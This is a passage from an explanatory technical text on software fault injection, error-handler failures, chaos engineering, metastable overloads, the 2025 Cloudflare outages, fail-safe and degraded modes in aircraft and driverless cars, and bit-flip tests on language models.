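Ballista's pass rule covers only crashes and hangs, so it would not have caught a broken speed limit. ASTAA also checks safety rules, such as that a robot must not move while its emergency stop is engaged. About 69% of the bugs caused a crash or hang, but this overstates how often robots fail that way, because many of the systems had no written safety rules to check. In one system that did, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without causing a crash or hang.

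These failures can also be the most dangerous. One robot compared its current speed with a limit. When the speed was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results, the comparison was always false, so the robot did not detect that it was going too fast and kept accelerating. Hutchison and colleagues point out that a vehicle that speeds near people can do much more harm than one that aborts and stops. For such a vehicle, an Abort may be one of the better outcomes on the CRASH scale.

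Most of the bugs were easy to trigger. A single wrong value in one field triggered 42% of them, and another 22% needed wrong values in several fields of a single message. Only 12 bugs required repeated bad values. However, the rest of the message often mattered. Some bugs appeared only if 10 to 14 fields met certain conditions. Live messages already met these conditions, but messages built from scratch rarely would.

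Most of the bugs were also easy to prevent. Checking individual values, for example by rejecting infinity, would have stopped 58 of them, and checking that values were consistent with each other would have stopped 40. Only 14 would have got past both checks.

Most of the systems in the study were prototypes, and finished products might have fewer such bugs. The team also did not compare ASTAA with other methods, so the results do not show how many of these bugs ordinary testing would have found.

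Developers do not always believe that an exceptional input could occur. ASTAA found that one robot arm would accept an unlimited negative angle, which could make it hit its own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. A few weeks later they accidentally triggered the bug, which seriously damaged an expensive tool on the end of the arm. They then fixed the bug.

*Robustness Inside Out Testing* (Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that starts with a bug in one small unit of code and works outward to find an input from outside the system that triggers it. Finding one proves that the bug is reachable, but doesn't show how often such an input will occur.

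## Why error-handling code fails, and testing it in live services

When a function reports an error in response to a bad input, the code that called it still has to deal with the error. The code that does this is an *error handler*, which might retry the operation, switch to a backup or stop the program. If the handler does the wrong thing, detecting the error may not have helped.

### Forty-eight catastrophic failures

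Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied how ordinary faults turn into serious outages in five widely used systems that store or process data on clusters of computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All five are designed to keep working when individual computers, or *nodes*, fail. The researchers randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported since 2010, about 40 per system, and traced each one through the bug reports, logs and source code.

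Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or lost data. In 44 of these (92%), the software had detected and signaled a non-fatal error but then handled it incorrectly. Only 25% of the less serious failures involved incorrect error handling.

| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|
| Handler ignored the error or only wrote it to a log | 25% |
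| Handler caught too many kinds of error and shut down the cluster | 8% |
| Handler was unfinished, with a "TODO" note in the code | 2% |
| Handler was wrong in a way that any test running it would reveal | 23% |
| Handler contained a more complex mistake | 34% |
| Something other than incorrect error handling | 8% |

The first three rows, which Yuan and colleagues call trivial mistakes, together account for 35% of the catastrophes. In one catastrophe, HBase was splitting a large section of a table in two. It had removed the record of the old section when a file system error stopped it from creating the new ones. The handler only logged "split failed", so the data was lost. In another, HDFS developers wrote a handler to shut down storage nodes that had the wrong software version, but it caught every kind of error, so a glitch in the central server brought down every storage node.

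The complex mistakes are harder to blame on carelessness. For example, one HDFS client had faulty memory, so almost every block of data it read looked corrupt. The central server accepted the client's reports without checking the blocks, and marked good data as unrecoverable for everyone.

Most of the 198 failures occurred on large clusters, but three nodes or fewer were enough to trigger 98% of them. A *unit test*, which runs a small part of a program on its own, could reproduce 77%. Finding the right test in advance is harder, because about three quarters of the failures needed more than one event, such as a write followed by the addition of a node, and in 88% of those cases the order of events mattered.

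This may explain why earlier fault injection missed them. The developers had already tested these systems with random errors, but an injected error reveals a bad handler only if the system is in a state where that handler runs. The researchers therefore suggest choosing a handler first and then constructing the events that lead to it.

The 92% figure is the share of catastrophes that involved bad error handling, not the probability that a handler will fail. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out the many errors that handlers dealt with correctly, which would also have to be counted to estimate coverage. The number of catastrophes is also small. For 44 out of 48, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 98%, and 21 of the 48 came from HBase alone. The sample includes only mature data systems and comes from bug trackers, where users are less likely to report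 configuration mistakes, so it can't show how common each type of initial fault is.

One could also object that some error can lead to almost any code in a large system, so almost any bug could count as bad error handling. The researchers reply that many of the bugs were visible in the handler itself. This is clearly true of the trivial mistakes but less clearly true of the complex ones.

### Searching for bad handlers

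Because so many of the mistakes were simple, Yuan and colleagues wrote a program called Aspirator to find them. It scans Java programs without running them and flags handlers that are empty, only write to a log, contain "TODO" or "FIXME", or catch a broad class of errors and then shut the program down.

The researchers ran Aspirator on nine systems with a total of 36,745 handlers. Each scan took less than 15 seconds. They judged 121 of the warnings to be bugs, 379 to be bad practice and 115 to be false alarms. They reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to the systems' developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. In the four Java systems from the original study, Aspirator could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures if developers had used it and fixed the bugs it caught. It could not have prevented most of the others, because it doesn't check whether the action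 a handler takes is correct.

Ignoring errors is also common in operating systems. *EIO* (Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues, 2008) analyzed how 34 basic error codes travel through Linux's file systems and three major storage drivers. An error code often has to pass through several functions to reach one that can act on it, and any of them can drop it. In 1,153 (13%) of the 9,022 calls to functions that could return one of these codes, the caller did not save it.

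File systems dropped error codes from 19.6% of write-related calls, but only 4.3% of read-related ones. Dropped write errors are especially dangerous because a program that receives no error will continue as if its data were safe. The team confirmed the problem in a few cases by injecting disk failures. For instance, when a write failed on a network file server, the client that had sent the data never received an error.

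Some dropped error codes are harmless. For one function, 53 of 54 calls ignored the error code, which suggests that ignoring it may be safe. But about 871 of the 1,153 dropped codes came from functions whose codes most callers ignored, so many of the omissions were probably not accidental. Gunawi and colleagues suspect that developers often ignore an error because the file system has no way to recover from it. Fixing that would require changing the file system's design, which a tool that only flags missing checks can't do.

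### Why developers neglect error handling

Error handlers, like the recovery code Candea and Fox described, seldom run and are hard to test. One HBase handler ran only if a node died at a particular moment while HBase was moving part of a table, and it then shut down the entire cluster. Nobody had tested it, according to Yuan and colleagues.

Sometimes developers are sure that an error is impossible. One empty handler in HBase contained only the comment "Will never happen", but the error could occur if a number grew too large for the computer to store, and ignoring it could have lost data. In other cases, developers don't know what causes the error, especially if it comes from another company's poorly documented code. A handler in CloudStack had the comment "Why this can happen? Ask God not me."

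A good handler also adds nothing that customers can see, so developers tend to put new features first when a deadline is close. Yuan and colleagues found five empty handlers when they ran Aspirator on its own code.

Even retrying a failed operation, the simplest response to an error, is easy to get wrong. Developers have to decide whether an error is worth retrying, and when. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2024), a study of retry code, reports that developers commonly under-test it.

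### Injecting failures into running services

One way to make handlers run more often is to cause failures in a service while people are using it. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix does this. The company started with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down virtual machines in its live service during working hours. Netflix's engineers came to routinely design their services to survive the loss of a machine. The company then injected other failures, such as slow or failed requests between services. It calls this approach *chaos engineering*, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook have used similar techniques.

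Netflix argues that it has to test the live service because it can't reproduce the whole system elsewhere and simulated customers don't behave exactly like real ones. Yuan and colleagues found that three nodes are enough to trigger nearly all failures, but they were reproducing failures that had already happened, each within a single data system. Netflix is looking for unknown failures among hundreds of interacting services, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict its argument.

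*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains the design of an experiment with the example of Netflix's bookmarks service, which stores where each viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, viewers should still be able to watch videos, but may have to find their place again.

Engineers first define the *steady state*, a measurement that shows whether the service as a whole is working. Netflix mainly uses the number of video streams that start each second, which follows a predictable daily pattern. The engineers hypothesize that this number will stay the same if the bookmarks service fails. Netflix's software randomly assigns 1% of users to an experimental group and another 1% to a control group. It sends each group's requests to its own new set of servers, and the two sets are the same size. For the experimental group, every call to bookmarks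 returns an error. Because this is the only difference between the groups, engineers can attribute a significant difference in stream starts to the failure rather than to the time of day or the new servers.

Netflix also limits the damage an experiment can do:

- Experiments run only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, when engineers are at work.
- An experiment stops automatically if it harms customers too much.
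- All the experiments running at one time can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region.

In an experiment on another part of the system, Netflix added about 900 milliseconds of delay to calls from one service to another. Each call occupies a thread, which can do nothing else until the call gets a response or reaches its time limit, and a service has a fixed number of threads for each type of call. The default is ten, which can complete only about 11 calls per second with a delay of 900 milliseconds. All the threads were soon occupied, and the service rejected new calls. It then stopped making the calls for a while and gave every user the *fallback*, a simpler default response. The problem was that the engineers had set the time limit for each call far above the normal response time, and the solution was to lower it.

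The fallback itself worked, and a test that simply made the call fail might not have revealed the problem. Netflix's tools can inject only one type of error at each point, and the company has learned that this can leave other failures untested. In one experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them, which the experiment had not simulated.

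Comparing groups can also miss harm to a small number of users. If a failure stops all streaming on a brand of television that 0.1% of viewers own, total stream starts will fall by only about 0.1%. Counting errors is more sensitive, but a single device that keeps failing can make a whole group look bad.

These experiments are much better for removing faults than for forecasting. Netflix's automatic system runs only the experiments it rates as safe, and skips services known to lack a fallback. Its success rate is therefore a poor guide to how the company's services would handle a typical failure.

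### Failures that outlast their cause

Fallbacks and retries can also make a failure worse. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes a service A that normally calls B, which calls C. When C becomes overloaded, B starts returning errors, so A falls back to calling C directly, which adds to the load on C.

Sometimes the overload continues after its original cause has gone, which engineers call a *metastable failure*. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Another program briefly interferes and cuts the server's capacity to 600. Requests start to time out and clients send them again, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep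 timing out and clients keep retrying even though no part is broken any more.

Engineers can break the loop by limiting retries. If clients could retry no more than 10% of their requests, the load in this example would never exceed 770. The server would still be overloaded while its capacity was 600, but it would recover as soon as the interference stopped.

Huang and colleagues classify 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade as metastable. They also collected 22 cases from 11 organizations, and *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that retries sustained more than half of them. The paper describes a similar collapse in a server running a language model. After a burst of requests ended, new calls arrived at only 60% of the server's estimated capacity, but retries kept refilling its queue. The server did not recover during the 720 seconds that the researchers held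 the load at that level.

Retries are still useful most of the time. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), researchers at a large cloud company write that such mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in public clouds, and that metastable failures are rare.

To find a metastable failure, a tester has to remove the fault and keep watching, because the system's behavior during the fault may look like any other overload. The disturbance must also be large enough. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) distinguishes between safe shocks, which a system recovers from, and unsafe ones, which start a self-sustaining overload. A test with a brief surge may therefore pass when a longer one would fail. Netflix-style experiments are poorly suited to finding these failures, since retries from 1% of users can hardly overload a service that everyone shares.

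### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, and blocks attacks and unwanted automated traffic. On November 18, 2025, visitors to many of those sites began to see error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the cause the same day.

One part of Cloudflare's software scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. It uses a file listing the *features* of a request that a machine learning model should consider. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. The software had reserved memory for 200 features, although it was using only about 60. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows. The resulting file had more than 200 features.

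The software checked the limit and correctly detected an error. But the code that received the error called `unwrap()`, a function in the Rust programming language that returns a result if there is one and otherwise crashes. The crash affected all traffic that depended on the bot scores.

Cloudflare was moving customers to this software from an older version, which failed without showing errors. It gave every request a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

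The cause was hard to find because the database change had reached only some machines. Each new file could be good or bad, depending on which machine ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers first suspected an attack. They distributed an older file, which restored most traffic by 14:30 UTC. Ten minutes later, a backlog of login attempts and retries began to overload the control panel that customers use. Cloudflare ended the overload by adding capacity, so nobody knows whether it would have ended by itself.

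### Which test would have caught it

Giving the software a file with 201 features would have triggered the crash. Ballista automates this kind of simple boundary test, which needs only one machine. But somebody has to think of testing the file, which Cloudflare produced internally. After the crash, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as carefully as input from users.

A chaos experiment could have found the weakness even if no one had thought of an oversized file. Engineers would make bot scoring fail for a small share of traffic and check whether web pages still loaded. Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* (2025), a plan it published a month later, that the software should have let traffic through when bot scoring failed. The test would also need to check the scores, because the old software kept serving pages when scoring failed and would have passed a test that looked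 only for errors.

Releasing the file gradually would have limited the damage. Cloudflare already did this with new software, but sent configuration files everywhere within seconds.

A tool like Aspirator could also have flagged the call to `unwrap()`. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), the company now bans the function outside tests and build scripts, and AI reviewers check all its code against this and other rules. Cloudflare believes these rules would have stopped the faulty code before release. They could plausibly have prevented the crash, but a developer would still have to decide what the program should do instead of crashing, and code that silently gave every visitor a score of zero would comply with the ban.

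The software should now keep using the old file if it can't read a new one, or let traffic through if there is no old file. This fallback is another error handler that will seldom run, so Cloudflare will have to keep testing it with bad files.

Another outage, on December 5, 2025, began when Cloudflare engineers used a safety mechanism, a "killswitch" designed to disable faulty security rules quickly, to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was to run other rules. This triggered a bug that had been in the code for many years, and sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. Trying the switch once on each type of rule would have revealed the bug.

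## Safe states and graceful degradation

Cloudflare's software can let traffic through when bot scoring fails, because most websites can manage without bot scores for a while. Designers of other systems also have to decide in advance what a system should do when it can no longer do its whole job. Stopping is the simplest choice and often the right one, but it isn't always safe.

### Fail-safe, fail-silent and fail-operational

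Designers usually make railway signals show "proceed" only while they receive a continuous electric current, so a cut wire or dead power supply makes them show "stop". This delays passengers but prevents a collision. Such a signal is *fail-safe* because it stops performing its function and goes to a safe state when something fails.

An aircraft's flight controls can't safely be shut off in flight, so they have to be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working despite a fault. Walsch (2015), in the lecture slides *Industrial Embedded Systems*, labels systems that are safe when shut off "safe=OFF" and those that must keep running "safe=ON".

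A *fail-silent* part produces no output once it has failed. This makes it easier for a backup to take over, because the failed part sends no wrong commands that conflict with the backup's. But this is safe only if the rest of the system can remain safe without the part's output. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving system from BMW with two steering systems and two braking systems but only one drive unit. A car that loses engine power can still steer and brake, so the drive unit may be fail-silent.

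Engineers use these terms inconsistently. After reviewing the literature, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, proposed stricter definitions. They reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep their full normal performance, and add a separate term for reduced performance:

| Term | Does the system still perform its function? | Is it in a safe state? |
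|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes, at normal performance or better | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Yes, below normal performance | Yes |
| Fail-safe | No | Yes |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes or no | No |

One example is a car whose steering uses two electric motors, A and B. If motor A fails, it applies no force. The steering is fail-operational if motor B can provide all the force the car normally needs, fail-degraded if B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving, and fail-unsafe if B is too weak even for that. Motor A does the same thing in all three cases, so testing it alone can't show whether its response is safe.

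Stolte and colleagues also use each term relative to a particular combination of faults. The steering may be fail-operational when one motor fails and fail-unsafe when both do. One combination that the designers overlooked can make a claim about the whole system false.

### What a usable criterion contains

The claim that a system "degrades gracefully" can be tested only if it specifies the fault, the service that must remain, the time allowed and the end state. If the fault isn't specified, a manufacturer can dismiss any bad result as out of scope. The time limit is needed because a valve that closes an hour after the tank overflows would otherwise pass.

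The table sets out two criteria in this form, one from aviation rules and one from a Japanese research project on steering.

| | Airliner with two engines | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The critical engine fails during takeoff | The main steering computer fails in a bend |
| Remaining service | A climb gradient of at least 2.4% once the landing gear is up | Normal steering |
| Time allowed | The pilot may not change the thrust below 400 feet | 240 milliseconds to restore steering |
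| End state | Still climbing, at 1.2% or more | In its lane, with the backup computer steering |

### Climbing with one engine out

The US rules, in eCFR's *§ 25.121 Climb*, and the European rules, in EASA's *CS 25.101 General*, give the same figures for the climb requirement. A gradient of 2.4% means the aircraft rises 24 meters for every kilometer it travels forward. At 75 meters per second, a plausible speed just after takeoff, it climbs 1.8 meters each second. The minimum is 2.7% for three-engine aircraft and 3.0% for four-engine aircraft.

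For a shallow climb, the gradient is roughly

(thrust − drag) / weight

Suppose drag equals 10% of an aircraft's weight. With one of two engines out, the other must provide thrust equal to 12.4% of the weight to reach a gradient of 2.4%. Both engines together then provide 24.8%, so the aircraft normally climbs at 14.8%. On a four-engine aircraft with the same drag, three engines must provide 13.0%. All four then provide 17.3%, which gives a normal gradient of only 7.3%. (A dead engine also adds drag, which this calculation ignores.)

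If both aircraft only just meet the rule, the one with two engines climbs twice as steeply in normal operation but less steeply after an engine failure. A buyer who looked only at normal climb performance would misjudge which aircraft climbs better after a failure.

The European rules require manufacturers to show compliance at every weight, altitude and temperature within the aircraft's operating limits. Engines produce less thrust in hot, thin air, so an aircraft may have to take off lighter from a high airport in summer. Manufacturers must also subtract a margin from the measured climb gradient when they calculate the "net" takeoff path. For an aircraft with two engines, the margin is 0.8 percentage points, which reduces a gradient of 2.4% to 1.6%.

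If an engine fails early enough in the takeoff, the pilot can still stop on the runway, and the end state is a stationary aircraft. Under EASA's guidance, test pilots demonstrate this with their feet on the rudder pedals instead of the brakes. The manufacturer measures the time from the engine failure to the pilot's first action, and must use that time or one second, whichever is longer. It then adds the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds at the decision speed, to allow for variation between pilots. In its 737 MAX assessment, by contrast, Boeing assumed that pilots would react immediately.

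### How long a fault can last

ISO 26262 calls the time available for dealing with a fault the *fault tolerant time interval*. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is the minimum time from when a fault occurs to a possible hazardous event. For the gas vessel with the stuck sensor, the interval was 21 seconds.

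Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, calculated this interval for a self-driving car that loses its steering in a bend. The wheels return to center, and the car goes straight until a front corner reaches the lane line.

When a car loses its steering at 100 km/h on a gentle expressway bend with a 380-meter radius, it takes 0.14 seconds to start leaving its path. It then travels another 23.63 meters in 0.85 seconds before reaching the line, for a total of 0.99 seconds. The team allowed half a second of this for the car to settle after its steering returns, which leaves 0.49 seconds to restore the steering.

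A tighter bend leaves less time, even at a lower speed. On a bend with a radius of 88 meters at 50 km/h, the interval is 0.74 seconds, which leaves 0.24 seconds. The team used this figure, the shortest, as its design target.

Detection and response together have to fit within the limit. A Texas Instruments (2024) safety manual for its microcontrollers lists a diagnostic's maximum fault-detection time separately from the reaction that follows. If a self-test ran every 200 milliseconds and switching to the backup took another 50, the car could miss the 240-millisecond target even though both mechanisms worked.

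Kaihara and colleagues kept a backup computer running the same calculations in step with the main one. When they injected a fault into the main computer, the backup took over in less than 10 milliseconds, and the car's path didn't change in the simulator or on the road. They injected the fault by triggering an error in the check that compares the computers' results, so the test measured how fast the system responds once that check reports a problem, not what share of real faults the check would catch.

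The simulator also gave longer intervals than the simple calculation, partly because the wheels take time to return to center, so the calculation erred on the side of safety. On the tight bend, for example, the simulator gave 1.03 seconds instead of 0.74.

The start of the interval is easy to record, because the tester injects the fault. Jones and colleagues point out that engineers still use subjective judgment to decide when the hazard begins. Kaihara and colleagues chose the moment the car reaches the line, but someone who chose the moment it hits a barrier would allow more time. Jones and colleagues propose using distances, speeds and road conditions to calculate a hazard score from 0 to 100, and ending the interval when the score passes a threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, though people still have to choose the threshold.

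### Averaging over degraded states

A system that can run at several levels of service needs a measure that covers all of them. Meyer (1980), in *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems*, introduced *performability* for this purpose, as a single measure that combines performance and reliability. Engineers often summarize it as an expected service level:

E = Σ pᵢrᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time that the system spends in state i, and rᵢ is the service it delivers in that state.

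Suppose two cooling systems, P and Q, each spend 90% of the time fully working, 9% with one fault and 1% with two.

| State | Share of time | Cooling from P | Cooling from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One fault | 9% | 50% | 45% |
| Two faults | 1% | 0% | 45% |
| Expected service | | 94.5% | 94.5% |

For P, the sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.945. For Q, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.45, which is also 0.945. If the equipment overheats with less than 40% cooling, P will provide too little cooling for about 88 hours a year, while Q will always provide enough.

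Meyer's original measure can distinguish P from Q because, as Meyer describes it in *Closed-Form Solutions of Performability*, it is the full probability distribution of a performance variable rather than just an average. An engineer can use that distribution to find the probability that cooling falls below 40%.

Even then, the service levels may not distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017), which models chips for use in space, assigns a throughput of zero to every failed state, safe or unsafe. This is correct for throughput, since a failed chip processes no data either way. But by the same method, a driverless car that has parked safely and one that has crashed would both score zero, so anyone measuring safety has to count the unsafe states separately.

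### A fallback that caused harm

Designers of driverless cars usually treat a stopped car as the safe end state. The industry calls this a *minimal risk condition*, meaning that the car has come to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash. Stolte and colleagues warn that this state is not necessarily safe, since the remaining risk may still be too high.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, who helped develop Ballista, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

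| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow down |
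| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she was seriously injured. It could have continued for up to 100 feet if the slipping wheel had not triggered the second fallback, which still did not detect her.

Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer by getting the car out of traffic. Doing it safely required accurate information about what the car had hit and where the car was, while staying stopped would have required neither. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car had failed to detect the woman's location and had incorrectly identified both the point of impact and its own position.

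Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so injecting faults by cutting cables or flipping bits might never have exposed the problem. A useful test would have put a dummy under a working car and checked whether the car moved.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 because a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes this description from Cruise in its *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed its investigation. Cruise stated that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

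Staying stopped can also cause problems. Cruise had been heavily criticized for earlier incidents in which its cars blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the decision to have cars pull over on their own. He recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it.

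Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise in the best possible light. But Cruise's own recall notice supports the main point, that pulling over was the wrong response.

### When a whole fleet waits

Asking a person for help works well if few cars ask at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go.

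Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to congestion in some cases. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over and park.

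For example, suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each of which asks for help once for every 10 minutes of driving during a power cut, and remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If all the cars were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute. The queue therefore grows until only 400 cars are moving, since those 400 send the 40 requests a minute that the staff can handle. The other 400 are stopped in the road, each waiting about 10 minutes for an answer. A trial with 80 cars would not reveal the problem, because they would send only 8 requests a minute and get nearly immediate answers.

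Waymo's account is consistent with this. The company writes that it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and that the requests had worked during smaller outages. But it did not publish how many cars stopped or how long they waited. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. If some cars lost their connection, hiring more remote staff would not have helped them.

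Engineers look for *common cause failures*, in which one event disables several parts at once. But ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines these as failures of two or more elements of an "item", meaning a system within a vehicle. A car that stops and waits at a dark traffic signal may pass every test for common cause failures, even if hundreds of others nearby are doing the same. AI agents that stop and hand their work over to a person could have the same problem if many do it at once.

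Waymo's solution is to give its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests for human checks, but the company had added those checks for safety. Cruise's experience shows why they can matter. Waymo would need to measure both how often cars block the road and how often they make a dangerous crossing, because reducing one could increase the other.

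A criterion for the fleet could use the same four parts as one for a single car. The fault might be a loss of traffic lights across a third of the city, along with most of the mobile network. The remaining service would be clear routes for emergency vehicles, and the time limit might be two minutes for any car stopped in a traffic lane. In the end state, every car would be either driving safely or parked out of the way. Testers could simulate the cars and intersections but would need to include the remote staff and communication links at realistic capacity.

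In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should require "some sort of proof" that its cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could cut power and communications while also blocking roads, and parked cars that are harmless in a blackout could then obstruct an evacuation.

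## Why learned components have no list of failure modes

Exponent found nothing broken in the Cruise car, yet the car misidentified its location and what it had hit. An engineer writing an FMEA for its perception software would struggle to describe a failure mode more precisely than "does not detect a pedestrian". The medical device manufacturer had the same difficulty with its border-finding algorithm and listed the failure mode as its own cause.

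Modern perception software, like a language model, is usually a *neural network*, which calculates its output from millions or billions of stored numbers called *weights*. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training program adjusts them until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to what its developers want. The argument that such a component can't have a useful list of failure modes goes like this:

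1. To estimate how well a system handles faults, testers need a finite list of the ways each component can fail.
2. Engineers can write that list for a conventional part because they know its physics and have a specification of what it should do.
3. A trained network has no specification for its individual parts, its weights have no separate functions to lose, and it often makes mistakes when nothing is broken.
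4. Testers therefore can't draw a representative sample of a network's faults, and coverage has no agreed denominator.

The conclusion holds for forecasting how a network will behave in service. It does not rule out injecting faults to find defects, and it does not apply to the chips that networks run on.

### Flipped bits

Radiation or wear can flip bits in any chip, including those that run a network. A tester can state which bits might flip, when and how often, so these faults have a fault model. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into three openly available language models, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, while the models answered 13 sets of test questions. They imitated processor faults by flipping a bit in an *activation*, an intermediate result of the calculation, and memory faults by flipping a bit in a weight. They ran each question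 ten times for each type of fault, choosing the location at random.

The table gives the three models' average accuracy on four of the sets, with the flip timed to occur as the model produced its first *token* (a word or part of a word).

| Task | No fault | Flip in an activation | Flip in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Science questions | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
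| Writing code | 42.4% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| Questions in many languages | 43.6% | 43.1% | 43.2% |

The first token in a multiple-choice test is usually the answer, so any damage from a disturbed activation appears immediately. In a long answer, a flipped weight continues to affect every later token. The DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a flip.

The models lost the least accuracy on the multilingual questions, where they were already so weak that a flip could do little further damage. Huang and colleagues conclude that such results are meaningful only when the model is already good at the task. A team that ranked models by how much accuracy they lost could end up preferring the worst one.

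The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit it hits. The models used a 16-bit number format in which five bits set the scale of the number. Flipping the top one can turn 0.5 into 32,768, while flipping the lowest of the 16 bits turns 0.5 into about 0.5005. Phi, the smallest model, scored 84.0% on the yes/no questions with no fault. When the researchers flipped the top scale bit, its accuracy fell to 62.8%. Flips in other positions left it between 80.5% and 92.9%. The upper end of that range is above the no-fault score, so it is probably noise.

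Memory faults did less harm in a larger version of Phi that uses only some of its weights for each question, because many landed in weights the model wasn't using. Counting these dormant faults as successes would inflate coverage, as does counting faults in memory that no program reads.

Bit flips can also occur during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes experiments that flip bits inside a graphics processor while it trains a model. These are stress tests with higher injection rates than those reported for real training systems, so the results can't be used to predict how often training will go wrong.

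Because testers know which flips they injected, they can calculate coverage. Huang and colleagues tried a defense in which the model generates its first token twice and starts again if the two copies differ. It caught 82.2% of the faults that made answers worse, and delayed the first token by only 3.4%. They also report "fault coverage" of 80% to 90% for a defense that adds checksums to some of the calculations, but that figure is the share of lost accuracy the defense recovered, so it isn't comparable with the 82.2%.

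But bit flips cause very few of a model's failures. Phi got 14.8% of the science questions wrong with no fault, and 18.2% wrong with a flip in an activation during the first token of every answer. Flips are far rarer in service. If one occurred in every million answers, flips would cause about one extra wrong answer in 30 million, while Phi would get 148,000 in every million wrong without them. Even a model that made only one mistake in 10,000 answers would make about 3,000 times as many mistakes on its own as flips would cause.

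### Copies of a model share its mistakes

Generating the first token twice works against bit flips because a momentary flip in one calculation doesn't affect the other, but it doesn't catch ordinary mistakes. Huang and colleagues set the models to choose the highest-scoring token every time, so a model that gave a wrong answer with no fault would give the same answer again, and the copies would match.

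Suppose a network misses one stop sign in 100. If two such networks made their mistakes independently, both would miss the same sign only once in 10,000. But two copies of one network, looking at the same image, will both miss the same one in 100, so the second copy adds nothing. Training the second network on different pictures should help, though perhaps not much. If it misses 30% of the signs that the first one misses, both will miss the same sign 30 times in 10,000 instead of once.

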